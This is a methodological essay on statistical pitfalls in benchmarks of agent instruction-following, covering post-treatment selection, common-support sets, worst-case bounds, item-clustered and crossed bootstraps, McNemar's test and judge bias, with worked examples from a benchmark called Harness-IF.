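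Excluding rules after the runs can have the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues drop a rule if at least half of the agents fail to produce the file or other output needed to test it. This protects agents from badly designed items, but it could also remove a rule because most models ignore it by default.

### Auditing a scoring rule before use

1. Run the checker on outputs that models wrote without the rule, and record the pass rate for each rule and model. Read some of the passes and failures to confirm that the checker is right.
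2. Score an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that outputs everything it can find. Publish their scores beside those of the real models.
3. Use separate labels for a missing output, a deliberate refusal and a rule that never applied.
4. In every breakdown of the scores, give the number of default-opposed verdicts in each group and, if possible, the pass rate without the rules.
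5. Test the judge against human labels for each kind of rule, using both habitual and unusual violations. Report how often it wrongly passes and wrongly fails a response, as well as kappa.
6. Have a second judge score a sample that includes default-matching and default-opposed rules, and keep the individual verdicts.
7. List the instructions that the scoring leaves out, and have people score a sample of them.
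8. Name any models used to select the items, and check whether the conclusions hold without those models.

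## Comparing models and conditions on the same observations

Even an accurate checker can score two models on different cases. Take the rule "if you change the configuration, run validation", which resembles Huang and colleagues' example of a conditional rule. An agent that doesn't change the configuration isn't scored on this rule. If one model changes the configuration in 80 runs and another in 40, their pass rates have different denominators, and the 40 runs may be easier than the 80. Comparing one model with and without the rule raises the same problem, because the rule may affect whether the agent changes the configuration.

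### When a rule gets a verdict

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 50 real agent applications, separates conditions that depend on the input from conditions that depend on the model's own output. "Respond only if these keywords appear" depends on the input, so it applies to every model or to none. "Follow these conventions when you use Markdown" depends on what the model writes, so each model's compliance rate is calculated over its own set of responses.

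Many instructions rarely apply. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 4,123 instructions from coding agents' context files against the agents' commits. Only 2,053 of the instructions (49.8%) had at least one commit that touched a relevant file. About a quarter of those had exactly one, so their compliance rates could only be 0% or 100%.

The evaluator also has to distinguish a rule that didn't apply from one that the agent wrongly thought didn't apply. Suppose a rule requires a ticket whenever the tests fail, and the agent misreads a failure as a success. *SIGIL* (2026), which scores agents on written procedures, counts this as a failure, because taking the wrong branch doesn't cancel the requirement. The mistake seems common. When Qi and colleagues removed the conditions from conditional rules that four models had failed, the models then followed more than 30% of them.

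A judge that sees only the final answer can't make this distinction. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) left conditional rules out of its study of judge models for that reason. A judge needs the logs or the final state of the files to know whether the condition held.

Missing evidence also needs its own label. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering agents, marks a result "unavailable" if the run or its log was incomplete, and counts it as unsuccessful. If the evaluator marked such results "not applicable" instead, a model that often crashed would be scored only on the runs it completed.

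### The configuration rule with and without the instruction

Suppose an evaluator runs the same tasks 100 times with the configuration rule and 100 times without it.

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Changed the configuration | 40 | 80 |
| Changed it and validated | 36 | 56 |
| Changed it without validating | 4 | 24 |
| Validation rate among eligible runs | 90% | 70% |
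| Violations per 100 runs | 4 | 24 |

The eligible runs are those in which the agent changed the configuration. Comparing 90% with 70% describes how often the agent validated the change in those runs. A colleague who has just received such a change might want to know that.

The difference between 4 violations and 24 measures how much the rule reduces unvalidated changes, which is a different question. Both arms keep all their runs, so apart from chance, the reduction is an effect of the rule. Both differences are 20 points only by coincidence.

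The drop in violations doesn't show how the rule worked, because the agent both made fewer changes and validated a larger share of them. If it had made only 40 changes but still validated 70% of them, there would have been 12 violations. By this calculation, fewer changes account for 12 of the 20 avoided violations and better validation for 8. If we apply the better validation rate first, fewer changes account for 4 and better validation for 16.

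The rule may also have raised the validation rate without ever leading the agent to validate a change. Suppose that, with or without the rule, the agent works carefully on 40 of the tasks, changing the configuration in each and validating 36 of the changes. Without the rule, it also makes hasty changes on another 40 tasks and validates only 20 of them, so it validates 56 of 80 changes, or 70%. If the rule merely stops the hasty changes, the agent validates 36 of the remaining 40, or 90%.

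### Selection after treatment

This is an example of post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers select or adjust cases using something the treatment may have affected. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) gives a standard account of the bias and reports such selection or adjustment in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

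Their own experiment shows how badly it can mislead. Participants read a short biography of a state judge, and some versions mentioned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The mention lowered average support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But among participants who afterwards placed her politics close to their own, it appeared to raise support by 0.26. The mention had made her seem more conservative, so the participants who placed her close to themselves were more conservative in the treated group than in the control group.

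Montgomery and colleagues also warn that finding no difference between arms in the variable used to select runs doesn't rule out the bias. If the agent changed the configuration in 60 runs of each arm, the 60 runs in one arm could still differ in kind from the 60 in the other.

*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock 2018) discusses a case much like the configuration rule. Researchers emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names, then compared how friendly the replies were. If an official didn't reply, there was no friendliness to measure, just as there is no validation to score when a run makes no configuration change. The effect on friendliness is therefore defined only for officials who would reply whichever name was used. Coppock describes three ways to proceed, and each has a counterpart here.

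The evaluator can bound the rule's effect on validation in runs where the agent would change the configuration with or without the rule. If the rule never causes a change that wouldn't otherwise have happened, there are 40 such runs in each arm. With the rule, the agent validates 90% of them. Without it, they are half of the 80 runs in which the agent changed the configuration, but the evaluator can't tell which half. That half could include all 24 violations or none, so its validation rate is between 40% and 100%. The rule's effect is therefore between a 10-point fall and a 50-point rise. Coppock's bounds for the emails were even wider, from −66 to +65 points.

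Alternatively, the evaluator can look for cases that are always eligible. Coppock used 719 matched pairs of officials in which both had replied, assuming, with no way to verify it, that each would also have replied to the other name. An evaluator of agents can more easily write tasks that explicitly ask for a configuration change. Nearly every run then gets a verdict, but the test no longer shows whether the rule discourages unnecessary changes.

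The last option is to define an outcome for every run. Coppock counted a missing reply as "not friendly", which gave an effect of −6.1 points, compared with −3.5 among replies alone. Doing the same for the configuration rule would wrongly make it look harmful, because there were 36 validated changes with the rule and 56 without it. The rule applies only when the agent changes the configuration, so runs with no change should count as satisfying it. On that count, 96% of runs satisfy the rule when it is given and 76% when it is not.

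### Keeping the observations that every model shares

For comparisons between models, Huang and colleagues recompute the Harness-IF scores on what they call common support, the observations for which every model has a clean pass or fail. The procedure is simple:

1. Give each observation a key made up of the item, the round and the rule.
2. Look up every model's result for each key.
3. Keep the key only if all the results are clean passes or fails.
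4. Recompute both Acc and AP-Acc for each model on the keys that remain.
5. Report how many keys were lost, which rules they concerned and which models caused the losses.

Of the 3,342 keys in Harness-IF, 2,430 (72.7%) remain in the shared set. The table compares this set with the full panel. The original results don't include verdict counts for the shared set, so the counts here are its number of keys multiplied by the 12 models.

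| | Full panel | Shared set |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 3,342 | 2,430 |
| Eligible verdicts | 37,616 | 29,160 |
| Eligible verdicts on default-opposed rules | 19,449 | 14,568 |
| Share on default-opposed rules | 51.7% | 50.0% |

The shared set contains 1,214 keys for default-opposed rules. Every model's gap between Acc and AP-Acc stays positive on this set, so the gap doesn't come from models having different denominators. The change in the mix of rules probably has little effect on this result either, since opposed rules make up about half of both sets.

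Only 2,488 results in the full panel were not clean passes or fails, but removing every key that contained one also discarded 8,456 clean verdicts. Opposed rules kept 75% of their eligible verdicts, compared with 80% for other rules.

### What a shared set leaves unsolved

The surviving keys may be easier or more uniform than the rest. A rule about a report file survives only where all 12 models got far enough to produce something the checker could score. This is likely to exclude tasks where some models fail to get that far, which are often the tasks where a developer most wants a comparison.

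The set also depends on which models are compared, and adding a model can only shrink it. In *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models were each given 24 tasks in which the agent received a correction when it first used a particular piece of information. In 31 of the 360 runs, the agent never reached that point and so never received the correction. One small model, whose tool calls the software often couldn't parse, accounted for 16 of those runs. Keeping only the tasks on which every model received the correction would have left at most 8 of the 24. The researchers kept every run in the main comparison, because dropping those without a correction would have meant judging each model on runs selected by its own behaviour.

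In Harness-IF, models tend to lack clean verdicts on the same keys. If each model had instead lacked one on a random 6% of keys, the average, only about 46% of keys would have had a clean verdict for every model.

Matching keys also doesn't remove selection within a task. In the earlier example, the agent was careful on some tasks and hasty on others. Pairing runs by task would solve the problem there, because the hasty tasks would drop out and both arms would show a 90% validation rate.

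Suppose instead that all 100 tasks are alike, and the agent's approach varies by chance from run to run. Without the rule, 40% of runs make careful changes, 40% make hasty ones and 20% make none. With the rule, the runs that would have been hasty leave the configuration unchanged. If the runs are independent, both runs change the configuration in about 32 of the 100 pairs. In those pairs, every run with the rule is careful, but half of the runs without it are hasty. The validation rates are still 90% with the rule and 70% without it, although the rule has not made the agent validate any change. The rates differ because the pairing matches runs on task and round but not on approach.

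The name "common support" can obscure this problem. In causal inference, it usually means that the treated and untreated groups overlap. In a drug study, for example, some patients of each kind received the drug and some did not. Researchers define those kinds by characteristics that patients had before treatment, so restricting a study to the overlap doesn't select on anything the drug did. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) uses the term in this sense. A group of tasks, such as those from one code repository, is in the common support if every agent has at least one run there. Harness-IF's common support instead depends on whether each run produced a clean verdict, which nobody knows until the run is over.

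Huang labels a comparison "unsupported" if the question covers tasks outside the overlap, unless the evaluator narrows the question or models the missing results. The same rule makes sense here, because applying scores on the 2,430 shared keys to all 3,342 requires an assumption about the rest.

### Worst-case bounds and scores over all runs

The evaluator can check how much the dropped keys could matter by restoring them and filling in only the missing verdicts, first as failures and then as passes. In Harness-IF, the pass rate over all eligible verdicts is 77.6%. Counting all 2,488 other results as failures lowers it to 72.8%, and counting them as passes raises it to 79.0%.

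The same calculation can test a comparison between models. If Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and StepFun 3.5 each lacked clean verdicts on the average 6.2% of keys, their accuracies would have these ranges:

| Model | Reported Acc | All missing verdicts fail | All missing verdicts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 80.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 67.6% | 73.8% |

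In the worst case for Opus, it would still be ahead of StepFun but might not be ahead of GPT-5.5. These bounds are very pessimistic. Most of the missing verdicts come from rules that never had occasion to apply, so there was no hidden pass or failure. For those verdicts, the bounds describe what could have happened if the rules had applied.

When an agent runs out of time or tokens, Zhu and colleagues count the run as an observed failure. They use bounds only for runs that nobody could score even after repeating them. *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for embodied tasks, also treats an exhausted budget as a failure. It recommends fixing the exclusion rules before seeing any results, and excluding both runs of a pair if a fault in the computing environment may have affected one of them.

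The other useful check is a score over all runs, such as violations per 100 runs. It needs no shared set, because every run counts. But an inactive agent commits few violations. In AGIBenchmark, the small model that missed 16 corrections satisfied every applicable process constraint in the ordinary condition but completed none of the 24 tasks. The evaluator should report task success beside the violation count. The configuration rule is not worth using if it cuts violations from 24 to 4 but the agent also stops making changes that the tasks need.

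### When one missing file affects many rules

The scoring of cascading failures can also change denominators. When one missing file causes several rules to fail, Harness-IF counts only one failure and treats the other rules as inapplicable.

This adjustment can give a higher score to the agent that made the larger mistake. Suppose an item has 20 rules, five of them about a report file. One agent writes the report, breaks two of those five rules and follows all the others, so it scores 18 out of 20, or 90%. Another agent never writes the report but follows the other 15 rules. The adjustment counts the missing report as one failure and excludes the other four report rules as inapplicable, so this agent scores 15 out of 16, or 94%. Without the adjustment, it would have scored 75%.

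Restricting the comparison to shared keys removes the four inapplicable rules for both agents. The agent that wrote the report then passes at least 15 of the remaining 16 and can no longer score lower than the other. But the restriction also removes at least one of that agent's violations. It is safer to publish the scores with and without the cascade adjustment, along with the number of runs in which the file was missing.

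Harness-IF excludes rules that at least half of the agents can't be tested on, which also changes the denominators. With 12 models, it keeps a rule if five fail to produce the necessary file but excludes it if six do, so one model's failure can decide whether the other models' verdicts on that rule count.

When most agents break a rule, a reference solution can help show whether the item is badly designed or the agents neglect the rule. Before testing any models, Zhu and colleagues wrote a correct solution for every task in AGIBenchmark and checked that it passed under each condition. If a reference solution for a Harness-IF item produced the required file by following the instructions, the evaluator would have good reason to keep the rule and count a missing file as a failure, even if most agents never created it.

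## Confidence intervals that treat the item as the unit

Each Harness-IF model has 2,430 verdicts on the observations that all 12 models share. If these verdicts were independent, a pass rate of 78% would have a 95% interval of about ±1.7 points. But they come from only 60 items, with about 40 verdicts each, and verdicts from the same item tend to agree, so the interval should be wider. An evaluator who overlooks this may report a difference between models that would disappear on another set of items.

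All the rules in an item share the same task, files and user turns. An agent that misreads the task early may break several rules through that one mistake. Harness-IF merges failures that follow from a single missing file, but other mistakes can still affect many verdicts. The three rounds also repeat the same rules on the same task.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the cost of this dependence with the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance of an average is than it would be with independent observations:

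design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of verdicts per item, and rho, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between items. Each verdict counts as a separate observation if rho is 0, while all 40 verdicts on an item together count as one observation if rho is 1.

Huang and colleagues don't report rho for single verdicts, so suppose it is 0.05. The design effect, which multiplies the variance, is then 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of that, about 1.7, from ±1.7 to ±2.8 points. The 2,430 verdicts carry as much information as about 820 independent ones.

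Some verdicts can be strongly dependent even when rho is only 0.05. If an item has about 13 rules in three rounds, each verdict shares the item with two other verdicts on the same rule and about 37 on other rules. A correlation of 0.6 with the first group and 0.02 with the second would average 0.05.

Adding rules to the same items helps less and less. With a rho of 0.05, an item can never count for more than 1/0.05 = 20 independent verdicts, so 60 items can never count for more than 1,200. Earlier, we calculated how many independent runs are needed to detect an effect. We also have to multiply that number by the design effect.

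Rho varies greatly between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it for programming tasks from the same repository and for mathematics problems from the same template. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, measured it for repeated attempts at one task. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) measured it for industrial maintenance questions generated from the same rule. The last column of the table shows how much wider the interval would be with 40 verdicts per cluster (a group of related observations).

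| Source | Cluster | Rho | Interval widens by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu | Tasks from one repository | 0.04 | 1.6 times |
| *ClawsBench* | Attempts at one task | 0.48 | 4.4 times |
| Qiu | Problems from one template | 0.74 | 5.5 times |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Questions from one rule | 0.90 | 6.0 times |

The formula is a planning tool, and it can be quite inaccurate. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates, the formula predicted that the standard deviation of the score would grow by a factor of 2.8, but on held-out questions it grew by a factor of 3.5. Most of the discrepancy disappeared once Qiu allowed for the limited number of templates available. After the runs, it is better to calculate the interval from the verdicts.

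*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for a simple average. To compute one, you subtract the overall average from every score, add up the results within each cluster, square these totals and sum them, then take the square root and divide by the number of scores. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, the figures were 0.51 and 0.46, so clustering doesn't always matter much.

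### The item-clustered bootstrap

The gap between Acc and AP-Acc is less convenient than an average, because it is a difference between two ratios that share some of their verdicts. A bootstrap handles this by drawing repeatedly from the items the evaluator has, to imitate the choice of a different set. For a benchmark with 60 items:

1. Draw 60 items at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
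2. Take every verdict from each drawn item, across all its rules and rounds. An item drawn twice contributes all its verdicts twice.
3. Recompute both Acc and AP-Acc from this collection.
4. Store the difference between them.
5. Repeat the first four steps a few thousand times.
6. Sort the stored differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Computing both scores from the same draw makes the comparison paired. The following toy data set covers one model and four items. Each item has five opposed rules and five other rules, scored in two rounds.

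| Item | Opposed rules passed | Other rules passed | Acc | AP-Acc | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| D | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| All | 28 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 82.5% | 70% | 12.5 |

Suppose the first draw is A, B, B and D. The model passes 66 of the 80 verdicts and 27 of the 40 opposed ones, so Acc is 82.5%, AP-Acc is 67.5% and the gap is 15 points. If the next draw is B, C, C and D, Acc is 87.5%, AP-Acc is 82.5% and the gap is 5 points.

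Four items allow only 256 ordered draws, so we can list them all instead of sampling. The 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 25 points. Drawing the 80 verdicts individually would give roughly 4 to 21, which is too narrow because it ignores the difference between items A and C.

The item interval is itself too narrow here, because four items give only a poor estimate of the spread between items. The t distribution is safer because it allows for that uncertainty. It gives an interval from about −8 to 33 points, so these data don't establish that the gap is positive.

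*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, groups turns within tasks, much as rules are grouped within items. It labels individual turns by type but resamples whole tasks. Some evaluators also resample the runs within each item. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), for example, resamples engineering tasks and then the three runs of each. Resampling whole items already captures the variation between runs, so the second step tends to count that variation twice and make the interval somewhat too wide.

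Evaluators should also decide how much weight each item gets. The procedure above counts every verdict equally, so an item with 27 scorable rules has more influence than one with 10. *ClawsBench* averages the attempts at each task, then weights all tasks equally. Either choice is defensible, but the bootstrap has to use the same weights as the published score. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

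### Why the gap is clear when the ranking is not

Huang and colleagues applied the item-clustered bootstrap to the shared observations in Harness-IF, with 2,000 resamples. The lower end of the interval for the gap was above zero for all 12 models, ranging from +1.06 to +4.83 points. But when they compared each model's accuracy with that of the next-ranked model, every interval for the difference included zero.

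Both comparisons are paired, so pairing alone doesn't explain the contrast. What matters is how closely the two scores move together from item to item. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between scores A and B, where r is their correlation:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Suppose every score has a standard error of 2 points. A model's Acc and AP-Acc will be closely correlated, because a hard item lowers both and because half of the verdicts used to compute Acc are also used to compute AP-Acc. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.9 points, so a gap of 5 points is easy to detect. Scores from two different models may be less correlated, because different items may be hard for each. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2 points and the interval extends almost 4 points either way, which is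 too wide to detect the average gap of 1.2 points between neighbouring models in Harness-IF.

Huang and colleagues put all 12 models in one tied group because none is clearly ahead of the next. This is cautious, but it doesn't mean that the first and last models are equally good. They are nearly 14 points apart on the full panel, and gaps between neighbouring models that are too small to resolve can add up to a difference that is easy to resolve. A developer choosing between two models needs to calculate the interval for that pair.

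### Variation between rounds

A model's pass rate on one item varied by an average of 15.6 points between its best and worst rounds, more than the 13.7 points separating the top and bottom models overall. Huang and colleagues conclude that comparing neighbouring models on a single round is uninformative.

That conclusion is right, but comparing the two figures directly exaggerates the noise, because the first describes one item and a model's overall score averages 60. A range of 15.6 points over three rounds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points. If items vary independently, the standard deviation falls to about 1.2 points for the average of 60 items, and to about 1.7 for the difference between two models. Noise of that size is enough to reorder models with neighbouring scores from one round to the next, but not the top and bottom models.

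But items may not vary independently. Huang and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.725 between rounds for whole models. If this refers to each model's overall score, that score varied between rounds by about 2.4 points, twice what we would expect if items varied independently. Something may have shifted whole rounds at once, such as a provider changing how it served a model. An item-clustered bootstrap would not capture such a shift, because it affects every item alike.

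Rerunning an unchanged system can show how much its results vary between runs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) did this on a set of customer-service tasks, with the runs three days apart. The success rate didn't change, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points. The study therefore treats differences of a few points on those tasks as ordinary variation between runs.

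When the budget is fixed, more items usually help more than more rounds. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an average over n items and T rounds into two parts:

variance = (variance between items) / n + (variance between rounds) / (n × T)

More rounds reduce only the second part. In Harness-IF, roughly 60% of the variance in a model's pass rate on an item persists from round to round. At that level, one round of 180 items would give an interval about a third narrower than three rounds of 60, for the same number of runs. Writing 120 more items is much more work than rerunning old ones.

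Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula that divides by all n × T trials. It would make these two designs look equally precise, so it is suitable only if every item is equally hard.

### McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no outcomes

McNemar's test is a simpler check when each task yields one pass or fail under each of two conditions, for example when an evaluator runs 100 separate tasks once with a rule and once without it.

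| | Passes without the rule | Fails without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the rule** | 60 | 22 |
| **Fails with the rule** | 8 | 10 |

The pass rate is 82% with the rule and 68% without it. The 70 tasks with the same result in both conditions don't favour either one, so the test uses only the other 30. If the rule had no effect, these should split about evenly. Calling the two counts b and c, Mustahsan and colleagues give the test statistic as:

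(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is (22 − 8 − 1)² / 30, or 5.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.018. The exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 in 30 coin tosses, which is 0.016. The exact test is the better choice when few tasks change.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 100 pairs were verdicts on 25 rules in each of four items, one early mistake could account for most of the 22, and the p-value would be far too small. The evaluator should then use one verdict per item or go back to the item-clustered bootstrap. The test also doesn't estimate the effect size, so the 14-point difference still needs a confidence interval.

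### Rules that recur across items

Drawing whole items treats them as independent, but they share rules. Each of the 256 scored rules in Harness-IF appears in about four items on average, and a hard rule lowers the score of every item that contains it.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives a variance formula for data grouped in two ways at once. The formula multiplies each source of variance by the average number of observations that share it. Suppose items account for 5% of the variance in verdicts, rules for 20% and everything else for 75%. With about 40 verdicts per item and 10 per rule in the shared set, the variance is 40 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.20 + 0.75, or 4.75 times what it would be if the verdicts were independent. This makes the interval 2.2 times as wide, compared with 1.7 times if we account only for items.

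Variation between rules matters more for the gap than for the ranking. Two models face the same rules, so a hard rule lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels when the models are compared. The gap compares opposed rules with a different set of rules, so these effects don't cancel. Clustering by item captures some of this variation because items contain different rules, but probably not all of it. A lower bound of +1.06 points could fall below zero if the bootstrap also resampled the rules.

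*DiagnosticIQ* is an extreme case, with about 45 questions per rule. Clustering by rule widened a typical interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and three leading models that had scored within a point of each other were no longer distinguishable.

### Crossed resampling

Owen's remedy is to arrange the data in a grid, draw rows and columns separately with replacement, and keep the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that if a draw includes one row twice and one column three times, the data in their shared cell count six times. For Harness-IF, the rows could be items and the columns rules. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) develops a method for three or more groupings, such as items, rules and models.

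Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. Owen shows that resampling rows and columns separately slightly overestimates the variance in large data sets, whereas resampling single observations can severely underestimate it.

Huang and colleagues used crossed resampling in their conflict pilot, which tested nine builds on four pairs of contradictory rules. The resulting 36 cells are not independent, because a build's habits affect its results on all four pairs and a pair's wording affects the results of all nine builds. The team therefore drew nine builds and four pairs with replacement, 10,000 times. In 9,652 of the draws, the three placements that had tied for first still ranked above tool descriptions, and skill descriptions ranked last.

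They say that this 96.5% is not a p-value. Four pairs are very few, and resampling can't show what would happen with a fifth kind of conflict. Only six of the nine builds produced the full order when analysed alone, so the order describes a tendency across builds and may be wrong for any one of them.

### Too few items, or the wrong unit

Qiu also measured how often nominal 95% intervals from a clustered bootstrap contained the true score. Coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For programming tasks from two repositories, it was 53%. With only one repository it was zero, because every resample is identical.

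By this standard, 60 items are enough for a reasonable interval if items are the right unit. But the 60 items in Harness-IF draw on only eight scenarios, each supplying working files for a kind of coding task. If items from the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent units may be closer to eight than to 60.

An evaluator can check whether the item is the right unit by resampling at several levels. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) had 27,000 trials from 704 videos of 352 actors. Resampling by video captured nearly all of the dependence, and resampling by actor only widened the intervals. In Harness-IF, an evaluator would compare the intervals from resampling runs, items and scenarios. If the scenario intervals are much wider than the item intervals, the item intervals are too narrow.

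In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against both bootstraps and clustered standard errors for small evaluations. In their simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate was accurate at every sample size. They generated the data from the same kind of model, which favoured the Bayesian method, but it generally did at least as well as the standard formulas when they changed the assumptions. Their warning is most useful when a model passes every item, because no resample can then contain a failure and the bootstrap interval has zero width.

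### Judge errors and uncertain labels

Random mistakes by a judge add noise to the verdicts, so a bootstrap already reflects them. It doesn't reflect a consistent bias, which is present in every resample. More votes from the same judge don't remove that bias, and they don't reduce the random noise much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that treating ten ratings of one answer as independent typically made the standard error 2.7 times too small. At that level of correlation, ten ratings provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and the three votes in Harness-IF would provide about as much as 1.25.

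A biased judge can still measure a difference between conditions well. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), two judges scored how well research proposals kept to their constraints, on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals 0.535 points lower on average than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But the average score fell by similar amounts under both judges when users pressed the models to keep improving a proposal, by 0.32 points under Opus and 0.34 under GPT-5.4.

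Pass-or-fail results varied much more between judges. With Opus as the judge, 8% of one model's pressured proposals counted as knowingly breaking a constraint, compared with 42% with GPT-5.4, because many scores were close to the cut-off. Harness-IF verdicts are also pass or fail, so its gap may depend more on the judge than Kruthof's averages did. An evaluator with verdicts from two judges can run the bootstrap on each set and compare the gaps.

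The labels that mark rules as opposed are also fixed in every resample. For rules that the nine probe builds labelled, the evaluator can draw nine builds with replacement in each resample and take a new majority. This would often change the label of a rule with a five-to-four vote, but never that of a rule with a unanimous vote. The human labels have no votes to resample, but the evaluator can switch a plausible share of them at random and recompute the gap. Random switching tends to shrink the gap, so this tests how much mislabelling the result can withstand and doesn't produce a confidence interval.
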